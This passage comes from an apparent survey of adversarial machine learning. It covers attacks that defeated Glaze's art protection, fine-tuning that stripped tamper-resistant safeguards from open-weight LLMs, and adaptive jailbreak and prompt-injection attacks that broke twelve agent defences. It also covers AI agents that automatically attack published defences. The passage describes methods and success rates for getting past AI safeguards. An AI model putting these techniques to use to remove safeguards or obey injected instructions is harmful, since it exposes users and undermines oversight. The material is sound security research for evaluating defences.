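A rate of 50% means that the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means that it worked.

Glaze did badly even before Hönig and colleagues tried to get around it. Its designers had found that forgeries failed for 4% of unprotected pictures and succeeded for 6% of protected ones. A forgery made from protected pictures should beat one made from unprotected pictures only if the first succeeds or the second fails, so it should win at most 4% + 6% = 10% of comparisons. The team measured 30%, using a standard fine-tuning program that differed slightly from the designers' own.

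They then tried four ways of removing the protection. The most effective combined noise with an ordinary image-enlarging model and had a median success rate above 40% against each tool. Glaze's designers had tested a very similar method and reported that Glaze withstood it. A more complicated attack, which used the generator's internals, did no better.

A forger can also try all four methods and keep the best picture. That picture beat forgeries made from unprotected pictures every time, but it was the best of four attempts compared with a single one. If all five pictures were equally good on average, the best of the four would win 80% of the time, so the median above 40% is better evidence.

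The judges were online workers because most artists the team approached were reluctant to join a study that might show the tools' limits. Trained artists might notice differences that these judges missed. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary people buy art too, and a few artists acknowledged that the forgeries of their work succeeded.

Zhao's group responded with Glaze 2.1. Unlike version 2.0, it protects against the specific methods used by Hönig and colleagues, who had shared their results before publishing. *Glaze* had already warned that future attacks could defeat the program and called it a "necessary first step". The group had disputed an earlier attack, IMPRESS, because its designers relied on automated scores and because it had little effect for artists whose work the generator had not already learned well. Hönig and colleagues addressed both points by using human judges and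 including five contemporary artists. Their best method succeeded about as often for these artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%).

A new version protects only the pictures that artists publish after its release. Forgers may already have copies of older pictures, and internet archives may keep them even if the artist uploads replacements. A forger can download protected pictures, wait for someone to publish an attack, and then use it on all of them.

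Whether an imperfect protection is better than none depends on how artists use it. If they would have published anyway, Glaze slightly lowers the quality of their pictures and may stop some forgers. Hönig and colleagues worry about artists who publish work only because they believe it is safe.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

Carlini uses the Glaze case to argue that when attackers publish should depend on whether anyone can repair the flaw. A website's owner can usually install a fix, so it makes sense to warn the owner and wait. As a student at Berkeley, Carlini found a way to change other students' enrolment. He kept the flaw secret for four years because everyone who had built the system had left and students couldn't stop using it. More recently, he gave OpenAI 90 days to fix a flaw that let him extract training data from ChatGPT.

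A flaw in an encryption method is different because, even if everyone switches to a new method, anyone who copied the old encrypted files can now read them. Carlini thinks attackers should publish such unpatchable flaws quickly, because more people will trust the broken method during any delay, and he counts Glaze's flaws among them. His team sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors but saw no reason to wait for a fix. If 1,000 more artists published work each week because they trusted Glaze, a 90-day delay would expose about 13,000 of them.

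Publishing an attack also helps more forgers learn how to attack the pictures already online, which harms artists who can no longer protect themselves. Carlini's argument is strongest when the attack is easy to find, as it was here, because the tools for the most successful attacks existed before the protections did. If an attack took experts months to discover, publishing it early would do existing users more harm.

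The same reasoning affects when to attack. Breaking a new defence before anyone uses it exposes nobody. If the defence can't be patched, each month of use adds people whom no later version can help. An unpatchable defence that is about to be released is therefore a more urgent target than one whose designers can update it for everyone.

### Safeguards for open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight language model and retrain it. Its developer may have taught it to refuse dangerous requests, but a little fine-tuning usually removes the refusals. The developer can't monitor the copies or take them back, so flaws in these safeguards are unpatchable too.

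Two defences from 2024 were meant to survive such retraining. Rosati and colleagues developed RepNoise, which trains a model so that its internal values for harmful text resemble random noise. They reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

The other defence, TAR, comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). It scrambles the model's internal values for dangerous topics in a similar way, then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights θ to minimise

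α · E[ L_harm(attack(θ)) ] + β · L_ordinary(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_harm is low when the attacked model still lacks the dangerous knowledge, L_ordinary is low when the model handles ordinary text well, and α and β balance the two. This is a form of adversarial training in which the attacker changes the weights instead of an image. TAR's designers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

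#### Why policy might rely on them

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, explain why claims of durability matter outside research. In 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, began to suggest durable safeguards for managing the risks of open-weight models. Some people argue that developers could be liable for negligence if others can easily retrain their models to do harm, and a California bill, SB 1047, would have written such liability into law. Supporters of open-weight models also have reason to hope that a safeguard works, because governments may restrict or ban these models if none does.

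Carlini, a co-author of the study, told Cognitive Revolution that he would worry if a rule required developers to use a defence that doesn't work. He left it to others to decide whether powerful models should be open, but wanted them to start from what is technically true.

#### Why Carlini expected them to fail

As soon as he read the TAR paper, Carlini assumed the defence was broken. One argument for these defences was that fine-tuning would fail because the gradients would be hard to follow, and he had heard the same argument for image defences in 2017. He also thought TAR repeated the early mistake of training only against one-step attacks.

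Carlini's second comparison, with one-step training, seems too simple. According to Qi and colleagues, the simulated attacks took several steps, although TAR's designers treated each attack as a fixed shift in the weights when computing gradients. Carlini's prediction was still correct.

#### What the re-evaluation found

Qi and colleagues chose these two defences because their designers had defined clear threat models and said what would count as failure. The researchers kept to those threat models and used the designers' released models. Small changes to the tests made both defences fail.

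One reason was that fine-tuning results vary by chance from run to run. The designers' figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues saw over five runs of the same attacks, but an attacker can keep the best run. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, TAR's model scored about 25% before the attacks, no better than guessing. After the best run of each of three attacks, it scored above 60%, close to the original model's score.

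Other ordinary changes to the fine-tuning also weakened both defences. TAR appeared to work partly by making the start of fine-tuning unstable, which resembles gradient masking. Both models regained much of the restricted ability after further training on unrelated, harmless material. They had evidently kept the knowledge, so it was misleading to say that they had "unlearned" it.

TAR's main results table averaged all 28 attacks, which hid a weakness that its designers had found themselves. Only two of the attacks belonged to the type that both teams found could get past the safeguard. If two attacks succeed completely and 26 fail, the average success rate is 7%, but an attacker who picks one of those two succeeds every time. In RepNoise's evaluation, about 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model, so the results were little evidence of how the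 defence would perform on new questions.

#### How the designers responded

The RepNoise and TAR teams both discussed the findings with Qi and colleagues. RepNoise's designers had already acknowledged that some stronger fine-tuning could overcome their defence. TAR's designers had released a second version of their model, which Qi and colleagues mainly tested at their request. This version no longer revealed hidden knowledge when the test was reworded, but it had become too cautious about harmless biology questions.

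In its conclusion, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., ICLR 2025) still calls TAR the first method to withstand rigorous testing, but only under the tests "that we consider". Its abstract claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning, far fewer than 5,000. Tamirisa et al. present this as evidence that progress is possible. Qi and colleagues partly agree, since the defences may make attacks harder in some cases.

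#### Where they stand in 2026

Newer safeguards have also failed against attackers who don't retrain the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used simple, well-known methods to raise attack success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96% on three sets of harmful requests. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) likewise treats resistance to fine-tuning as an incomplete test, because users can manipulate a model's prompts or internal values with far fewer resources.

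*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously test what their models can do once someone removes the safeguards.

The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* describes the barriers as "still frighteningly low" but improving. It considers *Deep Ignorance* (2025) the biggest advance because that method filters dangerous material out of the training data. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that this approach is sound in one sense, since a model can't repeat a fact it has never seen. But a capable model might learn the missing subject from a textbook the user supplies. Google's Gemini, for example, did exercises in a language with almost no speakers after reading a book about it. Filtering may therefore be least effective for the most capable models, which are the ones people worry about.

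### Realistic attackers

The forgers in Hönig and colleagues' study needed only ordinary image tools, not gradients. Critics have long argued that research on adversarial examples focuses on attackers who don't exist. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty defence papers used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real systems that an attacker would want to fool, and sorted them by what the attacker could submit.

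| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can notice | No compelling case found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | Disguising one of several people who are banned from a building |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam and malware |
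| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Many papers mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it would be easier to knock the sign over, and that the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The usual bounds on how much an attacker may change an image are also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures it is a large change under these bounds.

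In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made a similar argument from practice. They write that real attackers use simple tactics, so people who protect working systems have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. According to the project's website, researchers and practitioners wrote the paper together, and its evidence includes three real-world case studies and 100 phishing pages that evaded detection. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models that account for an attacker's costs. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) adds that academics carried out some supposedly real-world attacks, and that it isn't clear who else would want to carry them out.

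Later papers have drawn different lessons from this argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detection, uses it to argue against expensive defences and cites a lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to evade detection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) instead considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one.

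The absence of known cases of attackers computing gradients is only moderate evidence. Attackers have no reason to do so while simpler methods work, and they might start if defenders blocked those methods. It is also hard to tell from a malicious file what method its maker used. But the criticism gives researchers who test defences a sensible order of work, starting with what an unskilled attacker would try.

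Carlini accepts that the standard problem is artificial, and told Cognitive Revolution that no real adversary limits each pixel to a change of 8/255. He defends it because it is well defined and because anything researchers really want is "strictly harder". They still haven't solved it after ten years, so he sees little hope of solving harder problems first.

This argument is convincing if the realistic attacker can do everything the standard attacker can. Often each can do things the other can't. A spammer may rewrite an entire message but can't see the filter's weights, while the standard attacker sees the weights but can barely change the input. The spam filter's owner can also update it after each attack. A defence could therefore stop the spammer and fail the standard test, or the reverse. Work on the standard test has taught researchers how to evaluate defences, as the failures of TAR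 and RepNoise show, but users can't tell from a high score on it whether they are safe.

### Modest claims

Qi and colleagues want researchers to make narrower claims and define them more precisely. They compare such claims to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A safeguard for an open-weight model could likewise be useful even if it only kept ordinary users from accidentally removing the model's refusals.

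In early 2025 Anthropic invited people to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get its model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. Carlini thought preventing universal jailbreaks was worthwhile even if people could still defeat the model one question at a time, because it would stop someone with no skill from copying a working prompt off a forum. He added that developers shouldn't declare victory after solving only that part of the problem.

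Under the 2019 guidelines, an attack that doesn't involve fine-tuning can't refute a claim about fine-tuning. It can still show that the claim is too narrow for the people who depend on it, and the attacker should report the result that way. If a paper's abstract describes release as safe but the threat model covers only a few kinds of fine-tuning, that mismatch is worth exposing.

It also matters whether anything enforces the limit on the attacker. A safe that resists a break-in for fifteen minutes is useful because a guard may come by in that time. Nobody interrupts a person who has downloaded a model, so a limit on fine-tuning steps only measures how much work an attack will take.

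Modest claims tend to be less exciting to attack, and they may hold up, as those for cascade adversarial training did in 2018. Qi and colleagues chose targets by how clearly the designers stated what would count as failure. Clear claims are easier to test, but if attackers test only those and publish only breaks, careful designers will look worse than vague ones whose defences go untested. Publishing the cases where a narrow claim holds up would make that less likely.

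## 2025–2026: defences for language models

Someone who attacks a language model through a website can't retrain it and has only text to work with. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt meant to get harmful content from a model whose developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model may obey them. This matters most for agents, which can use tools to send messages, change files or spend money. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email assistant that deletes the user's messages because of an instruction hidden in a PDF.

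### Why the older tools work badly on text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an image, an attacker can darken a pixel from 153 to 151, and the slope of the loss predicts the effect fairly well. There is nothing in between two tokens, so an attacker on text has to swap whole tokens, and the slope is a poor guide to the effect of a swap. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 10⁹⁰ sequences. That is far fewer than the 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions of a small photograph, but PGD can search the photographs by following the slope.

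GCG, the best-known gradient attack on text, uses gradients to choose promising token swaps and then tests them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) put the total at 256,000 queries to choose 20 tokens, with 512 queries at each of 500 steps. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG to agents in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Kurakin and colleagues cite that work as showing that such methods are less effective on larger, newer models.

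An attack's success is also hard to score because harmful text has no formal definition, whereas a wrong label is easy to recognise. Early studies checked whether a reply contained certain phrases. Most studies now use another language model to judge the reply. Prompt injection is easier to score, because a researcher can check whether the agent carried out the attacker's action.

### Problems without a natural limit

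Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that the field has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate before solving the simpler ones. (The version published at ICML in 2026 has the blunter title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.) Image attacks needed a bound on how much the image could change, because an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog hasn't fooled the classifier. Jailbreaks have no natural bound, because developers never want their model to explain how to build a bomb, whatever the prompt, so attackers may write anything they like.

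Without a bound on how much an attacker can change the input, readers lose several ways of judging a claim from the paper alone. For example, they can't check that accuracy falls as the bound grows, or convert a detector's claim into a classifier's claim at half the distance. Developers also update commercial models without notice, so two teams may unknowingly test different systems.

One objection is that researchers have stopped studying toy problems and started on important ones. Rando and colleagues agree that attacks on loosely defined problems are worth publishing when the harm is clear, but they want work aimed at scientific understanding to use narrow, precisely defined problems. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this is mostly progress against average attacks, and that most models still produce harmful text under determined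 attack. That reply doesn't quite justify the 2026 title, because a model that takes far more attempts to fool has improved, even if it shouldn't be called secure.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques, much as Tramèr and colleagues had chosen thirteen image defences in 2020. They left out designs in which an agent's actions are planned before it reads untrusted material, because their attacks were bound to fail in most test cases. The twelve are therefore not a random sample, and they do not cover every kind of defence.

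All the attacks followed the same cycle: propose some text, score the result, keep the best attempts and revise them. The team used four kinds:

- **Gradient attacks.** They used GCG on only one defence because they considered such methods unreliable.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model proposed attacks, received a score for each, and had its weights adjusted to favour what worked.
- **Search.** A language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per case.
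- **People.** More than 500 participants entered an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded. Where there are two figures, the first is for a fixed attack supplied with AgentDojo, a public test in which agents do simulated office and travel tasks. The second is for the search attack on 80 AgentDojo cases. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the test of MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. Against Gemini without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time and the search attack 100%.

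| Type | Defence | How it is meant to work | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 28% → 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% → 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds an automatically optimised prompt against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
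| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 5% → 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Flags suspicious text with a small classifier | 15% → 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Same | 26% → 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Same | 0% → 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Commercial filter from Google | 28% → 90% |
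| Secret | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Every case |
| Secret | MELON | Runs the agent again on a hidden task and looks for the same tool calls | 0% → 89% |

The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper, for example, reported 2% on AgentDojo, and the Data Sentinel paper reported that the defence missed almost no attacks.

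An attack's success rate without a defence matters as much as its rate with one. Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate against Gemini only from 30% to 28%. Nasr and colleagues measured a rate of 1% with Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, but the rate without Spotlighting was only 5%. The fixed attack never succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini, so any defence tested on that model would have had a perfect score against it. The search attack still succeeded against the same undefended model 75% of the time.

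PIGuard held up best of the twelve defences, but it also blocked harmless text, which cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. The prompting defences had little effect on ordinary tasks, and the team concluded that they added no robustness. That fits the results for Gemini but not those for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. The search's results varied a lot from run to run, so a repeat might show a smaller difference. The team expected a larger search budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, but didn't test this.

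### People against algorithms

The competition and the automated search both covered 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded on each of the 29. As a group, people also needed fewer queries.

This compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. If each run independently had a 69% chance of success, three runs would succeed at least once about 97% of the time (1 − 0.31³). The true gain would probably be smaller, because some combinations are harder than others. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. The results are therefore stronger evidence for recruiting many attackers than for the idea that a typical expert beats an algorithm.

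The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defence in such a competition. Against one Gemini model, 12.8% of submissions succeeded without the Protect AI filter and 32.5% succeeded with it. The filter is unlikely to have made attacks that much easier. The gap is more likely due to differences in who took part and how often they tried.

By late 2026, few existing attacks seemed to work on some models. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from a large public competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. These attacks are old and were written for other models, so this is close to a static evaluation. In the team's own tests, with safeguards outside the model switched off, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every automated attack by three weaker models within 150 queries. A stronger attacking model succeeded in 13% of cases with the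 same query limit and in 34% with a higher one.

### Other re-evaluations

In March 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues broke eight defences against prompt injection (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). They used white-box attacks on agents built on two small models, and every defence they tested on either agent failed more than half the time. To get past a detector, they used a single loss function with two goals, making the agent use the attacker's tool and making the detector accept the text. When the agent and the detector split text into different tokens, they alternated between the two goals, as Carlini had against the honeypot defence. A detector that had caught 61% of the original injections caught only 1% of the new ones on one agent and 10% on the other. Zhan and colleagues didn't test combined defences or measure how much each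 defence interfered with ordinary tasks.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence is installed and sees only whether an injection worked. Their program revises each attack six times. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this raised attack success against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. The 28.0% is consistent with the earlier 71% for PIGuard, since Nasr and colleagues used a different model, far more queries and the detector's scores.

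The AutoDojo study also comes partly from people who build defences. Two of its authors helped design PIGuard and DRIFT, which are among the ten defences it tests, and they published results that make both look weaker. Several authors also designed ROPE, which did well in the same tests, so an outside team should repeat the ROPE tests.

Ma and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on how much the user's request left open. PIGuard failed 17.3% of the time when the request named the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on a to-do list. An attacker should therefore check which kinds of task a defence's designers tested. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports a similar gap between test methods. Across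 the existing defences it tested on one small model, the strongest fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attacks 41.8%.

### Warning signs for language-model defences

Several studies now show that near-zero attack success on a fixed public test is weak evidence of robustness. Nasr and colleagues write that defences with such results are often among the easiest to break, and MetaSecAlign fits that description. But these defences aren't necessarily worse than others. Of the seven add-on defences they tested on Gemini, PIGuard and MELON had the lowest attack success rates under both the fixed attack and the search attack. A low attack success rate gives an attacker a reason to test further, especially if the paper doesn't report the rate for the undefended model.

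Designers may also have tested their defence with a generic attack that wasn't adapted to defeat it. Zhan and colleagues compared generic and adapted attacks. One defence paraphrases incoming text to disrupt strings built by GCG. On the Llama agent, a generic GCG string succeeded 8% of the time, and one designed to survive paraphrasing succeeded 54% of the time. Against a filter that rejects unnatural text, adapting the attack raised its success rate from 22% to 61%. This is good evidence, but it covers only two defences and two small models.

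The evidence about secrets comes from fewer cases. MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing what task it gives the agent on the second run. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the search attack succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence and still succeeded 76% of the time with none. Data Sentinel failed too, as AI-Guardian had among image defences. These failures don't rule out a small secret that the defender can easily replace, which the 2019 guidelines allow.

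Automatic judges can make a defence look weaker or stronger than it is. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence can look too strong if it contains a filter similar to the judge, because both may miss the same harmful replies. Scores can also mislead attackers. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their reinforcement-learning program got high scores by repetition without achieving anything useful, and the team then checked all its attacks by hand. These failures are well documented, but nobody has counted how often they change a paper's conclusion. Publishing a sample of the judged replies would let readers check the judge's decisions.

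### What filters and layers can do

Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. Fixed tests are reasonable evidence for this weaker claim, because someone who copies an old attack from the internet is doing much the same thing as the test. PIGuard reduced the fixed attack's success on Gemini from 30% to 0%, but the agent lost nearly half its ordinary usefulness. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the agent does.

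Filters also make attacks slower. When the search succeeded on Gemini, it typically needed 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. That is still a small number, but the extra attempts could matter if the operator notices them and blocks the sender.

The success rate of a single attack is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, a hundred would have succeeded over 99% of the time, so some targets seem to resist however often the attacker tries.

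Adding layers to a defence helps only if they don't fail together. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-layer defence against attackers who plant false documents in the collection a model uses to answer questions. The layers screen new documents, rank the retrieved ones by how trustworthy they seem, and compare the answers of three language models. The defence cut the success rate of an existing attack from 79% to 1%. Mohanty and colleagues then adapted the attack to get past the first layer, and it succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. All three models read the same false documents, so they tended to give the same wrong answer.

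In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) reports a better result for layered defences. One of his detectors caught all 20 test cases before an adaptive attack and none after it, but his full set of detectors still caught all 20. The attack was designed to evade only the single detector, though, and an attack on the whole set might do better.

### Restricting what the system may do

Other defences limit the damage when the model is fooled. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the agenda to everyone invited to Tuesday's meeting. The plan is to find the meeting, read the list of participants and send the agenda. If the calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to delete files, the agent won't delete them, because the plan has no such step. The entry could still contain a false address,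 so CaMeL also records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. An ordinary program checks these records before the agent uses a tool.

CaMeL is closer to a certified defence than to a filter. It depends on correct rules, records and code rather than on recognising malicious text. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the records are wrong from the start if a user pastes in text from an untrusted source. CaMeL's designers have shown that information can also leak through side channels, indirect routes that the checks don't cover.

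The restrictions also make agents less useful. Narisetty and colleagues report that in its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No injection within its threat model succeeded in those tests. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL was the most effective overall of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of five models. These agents have particular trouble when they must read a document to find out what to do, because they can't fix a plan in advance.

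Adaptive tests of these designs are still rare. Nasr and colleagues, five of whom had helped design CaMeL, had a sound reason not to test it, but they suggested testing such defences on tasks where the data affects the plan.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. On one small model, Progent reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. A hand-written adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but it was probably weak, because an adaptive attacker can always use the fixed attack and do at least as well. On another model, AutoDojo succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time, which is still low.

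Simple checks outside the model have also done well on the narrower task of protecting secrets. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from models with nine different defence setups. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A program that checked each reply before sending it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This doesn't prove that the program is secure, but the attack was long and adaptive.

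### Ranking the claims

If a filter or special prompt has been evaluated only on fixed tests, an attacker should start with an automatic tool such as AutoDojo, which can serve the purpose that AutoAttack served for image classifiers. The defence will very probably fail, so it deserves an expert's time mainly if many people rely on it, as they may on a commercial product like Model Armor.

Few developers claim that a model that has learned to resist attacks never fails, so it is more useful to measure how often it fails than to try to refute the claim. A useful measurement reports how often the model fails after one, ten and a hundred attempts, and how capable the attacker was. A new test is most informative when it uses a stronger attacker than the developer did.

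Attacking defences that restrict the system is the best use of an expert's time, because the outcome is least certain and few people have tried. The attacker should begin with tasks in which untrusted data has to influence the agent's actions, then check who writes the rules, whether the records of where data came from can be wrong, and whether any action goes unchecked. If a language model writes the rules or makes the final decision, the attacker may be able to fool that model too.

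An attacker who stays within the threat model can refute a claim that certain actions are impossible by making the agent take one of them. Getting a false statement into the agent's summary doesn't refute the claim if the designers promised only to control the agent's tools.

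## 2025–2026: AI agents that attack defences

Researchers have to choose which defences to attack because few people can build an adaptive attack and each one takes time. If an AI agent could do the work for a few dollars, they could attack every published defence. In early 2025, Carlini and colleagues measured how close agents were to this with AutoAdvExBench, their collection of image defences. The agent gets a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them. It has to return altered images that the defended model mislabels.

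### From 612,495 papers to 46

The team began with 612,495 papers, almost all of those posted on the preprint server arXiv in ten years. A simple text filter picked out just over 10,000 that seemed to concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o cut these to 1,652 that might propose a defence. The team then dropped papers without a link to code and went through the rest by hand, keeping 211 that clearly proposed defences and differed from one another. They got 46 of these to run, which yielded 51 implementations because some papers contain several defences and other researchers had rebuilt some of the defences.

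Removing near-duplicates stopped variants of adversarial training from dominating the score. If 30 of 50 defences were such variants, and an attack either worked on all of them or on none, that one result would decide 60% of the score. But the selection also means the score can't measure what share of all published defences would fail. The same is true of the thirteen breaks of 2020.

The last step removed 165 of 211 papers, or 78%. The experience of Carlini and colleagues suggests that published code is weak evidence that anyone can test a claim, though they don't accuse these papers of errors. Designers would make their claims easier to test by also releasing the trained model and a list of exact software versions.

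### Where the agents got stuck

Coding agents built for other tasks broke none of the defences. The team therefore built its own agent, which follows the steps a person would take:

1. Run the defence on an image and get a probability for each class.
2. Rewrite that computation so that gradients can pass through it.
3. Take a single FGSM step to check that the gradients point in a useful direction.
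4. Extend the single step to PGD.

The table shows how many of the 51 implementations each model got through at each stage.

| Model | Ran the defence | Got gradients | FGSM worked | PGD worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best but failed on 40 implementations. Half of these failures came at the first stage, before any attack had started, mostly because the defence processed its input with complicated code that the agent couldn't convert. Another nine came at the second stage, where some part of the defence had no obvious differentiable version.

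The later failures are more like those human attackers have studied since 2016. In one case, the agent invented a gradient for a step that had none, using the sum of the image's pixel values, which gave the attack no useful direction. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent could take attack steps, but they didn't produce adversarial examples, and it never found the right remedy.

Giving the agent the defence's paper didn't help and sometimes made it do worse. Carlini and colleagues think it got stuck too early for the paper's ideas to matter. Even a paper describing a successful attack on the same defence made no significant difference. The models also failed to break any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

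### What counted as success, and what it cost

An agent succeeds if it pushes a defence's robust accuracy below half of its clean accuracy. For a defence with 90% clean accuracy, the threshold is 45%.

This scoring method is convenient, but it doesn't measure whether an attack disproves a defence's claim. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model has 87.3% clean accuracy, and RobustBench lists its robust accuracy as 44.04%, less than half a point above the threshold. A slightly better attack would count as a success, even though the designers claimed only 45.8%. An attack that cut a defence's robust accuracy from a claimed 80% to 50% would count as a failure if the defence had 90% clean accuracy. The team also used the same standard bounds for every defence, whatever its designers had claimed, and sometimes tested simplified versions. They warn readers not to treat a success as a definitive break.

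The attacks cost from $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 with o1. Since Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 13% of the real defences, each success cost about $4. Carlini and colleagues also report 24 to 56 hours of computing on one graphics card, but it is unclear whether this is the total for all 75 defences in the collection or the time for each one.

The other 24 defences come from a self-study course whose teachers rewrote published defences as short, clean exercises. Agents did far better on these. The table combines results from March 2025 with those in the version Carlini and colleagues published at ICML later that year.

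| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best group of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. A good score on the exercises was therefore a poor guide to how well an agent would attack real defences. The agents' combined result is the most relevant for judging defences, because an attacker can run several agents and keep the best attack.

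These scores are out of date. Nobody seems to have published AutoAdvExBench results for 2026 models, and the latest model on Carlini's page of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so today's models would probably break well over 37%.

### Agents that improve the attacks

*Claudini* (2026) instead had agents write better attack algorithms. Each agent received more than 30 published gradient-based attacks on language models, along with their scores and a fixed computing budget. The agent proposed a new method, ran it, studied the result and tried again, usually for about a hundred rounds.

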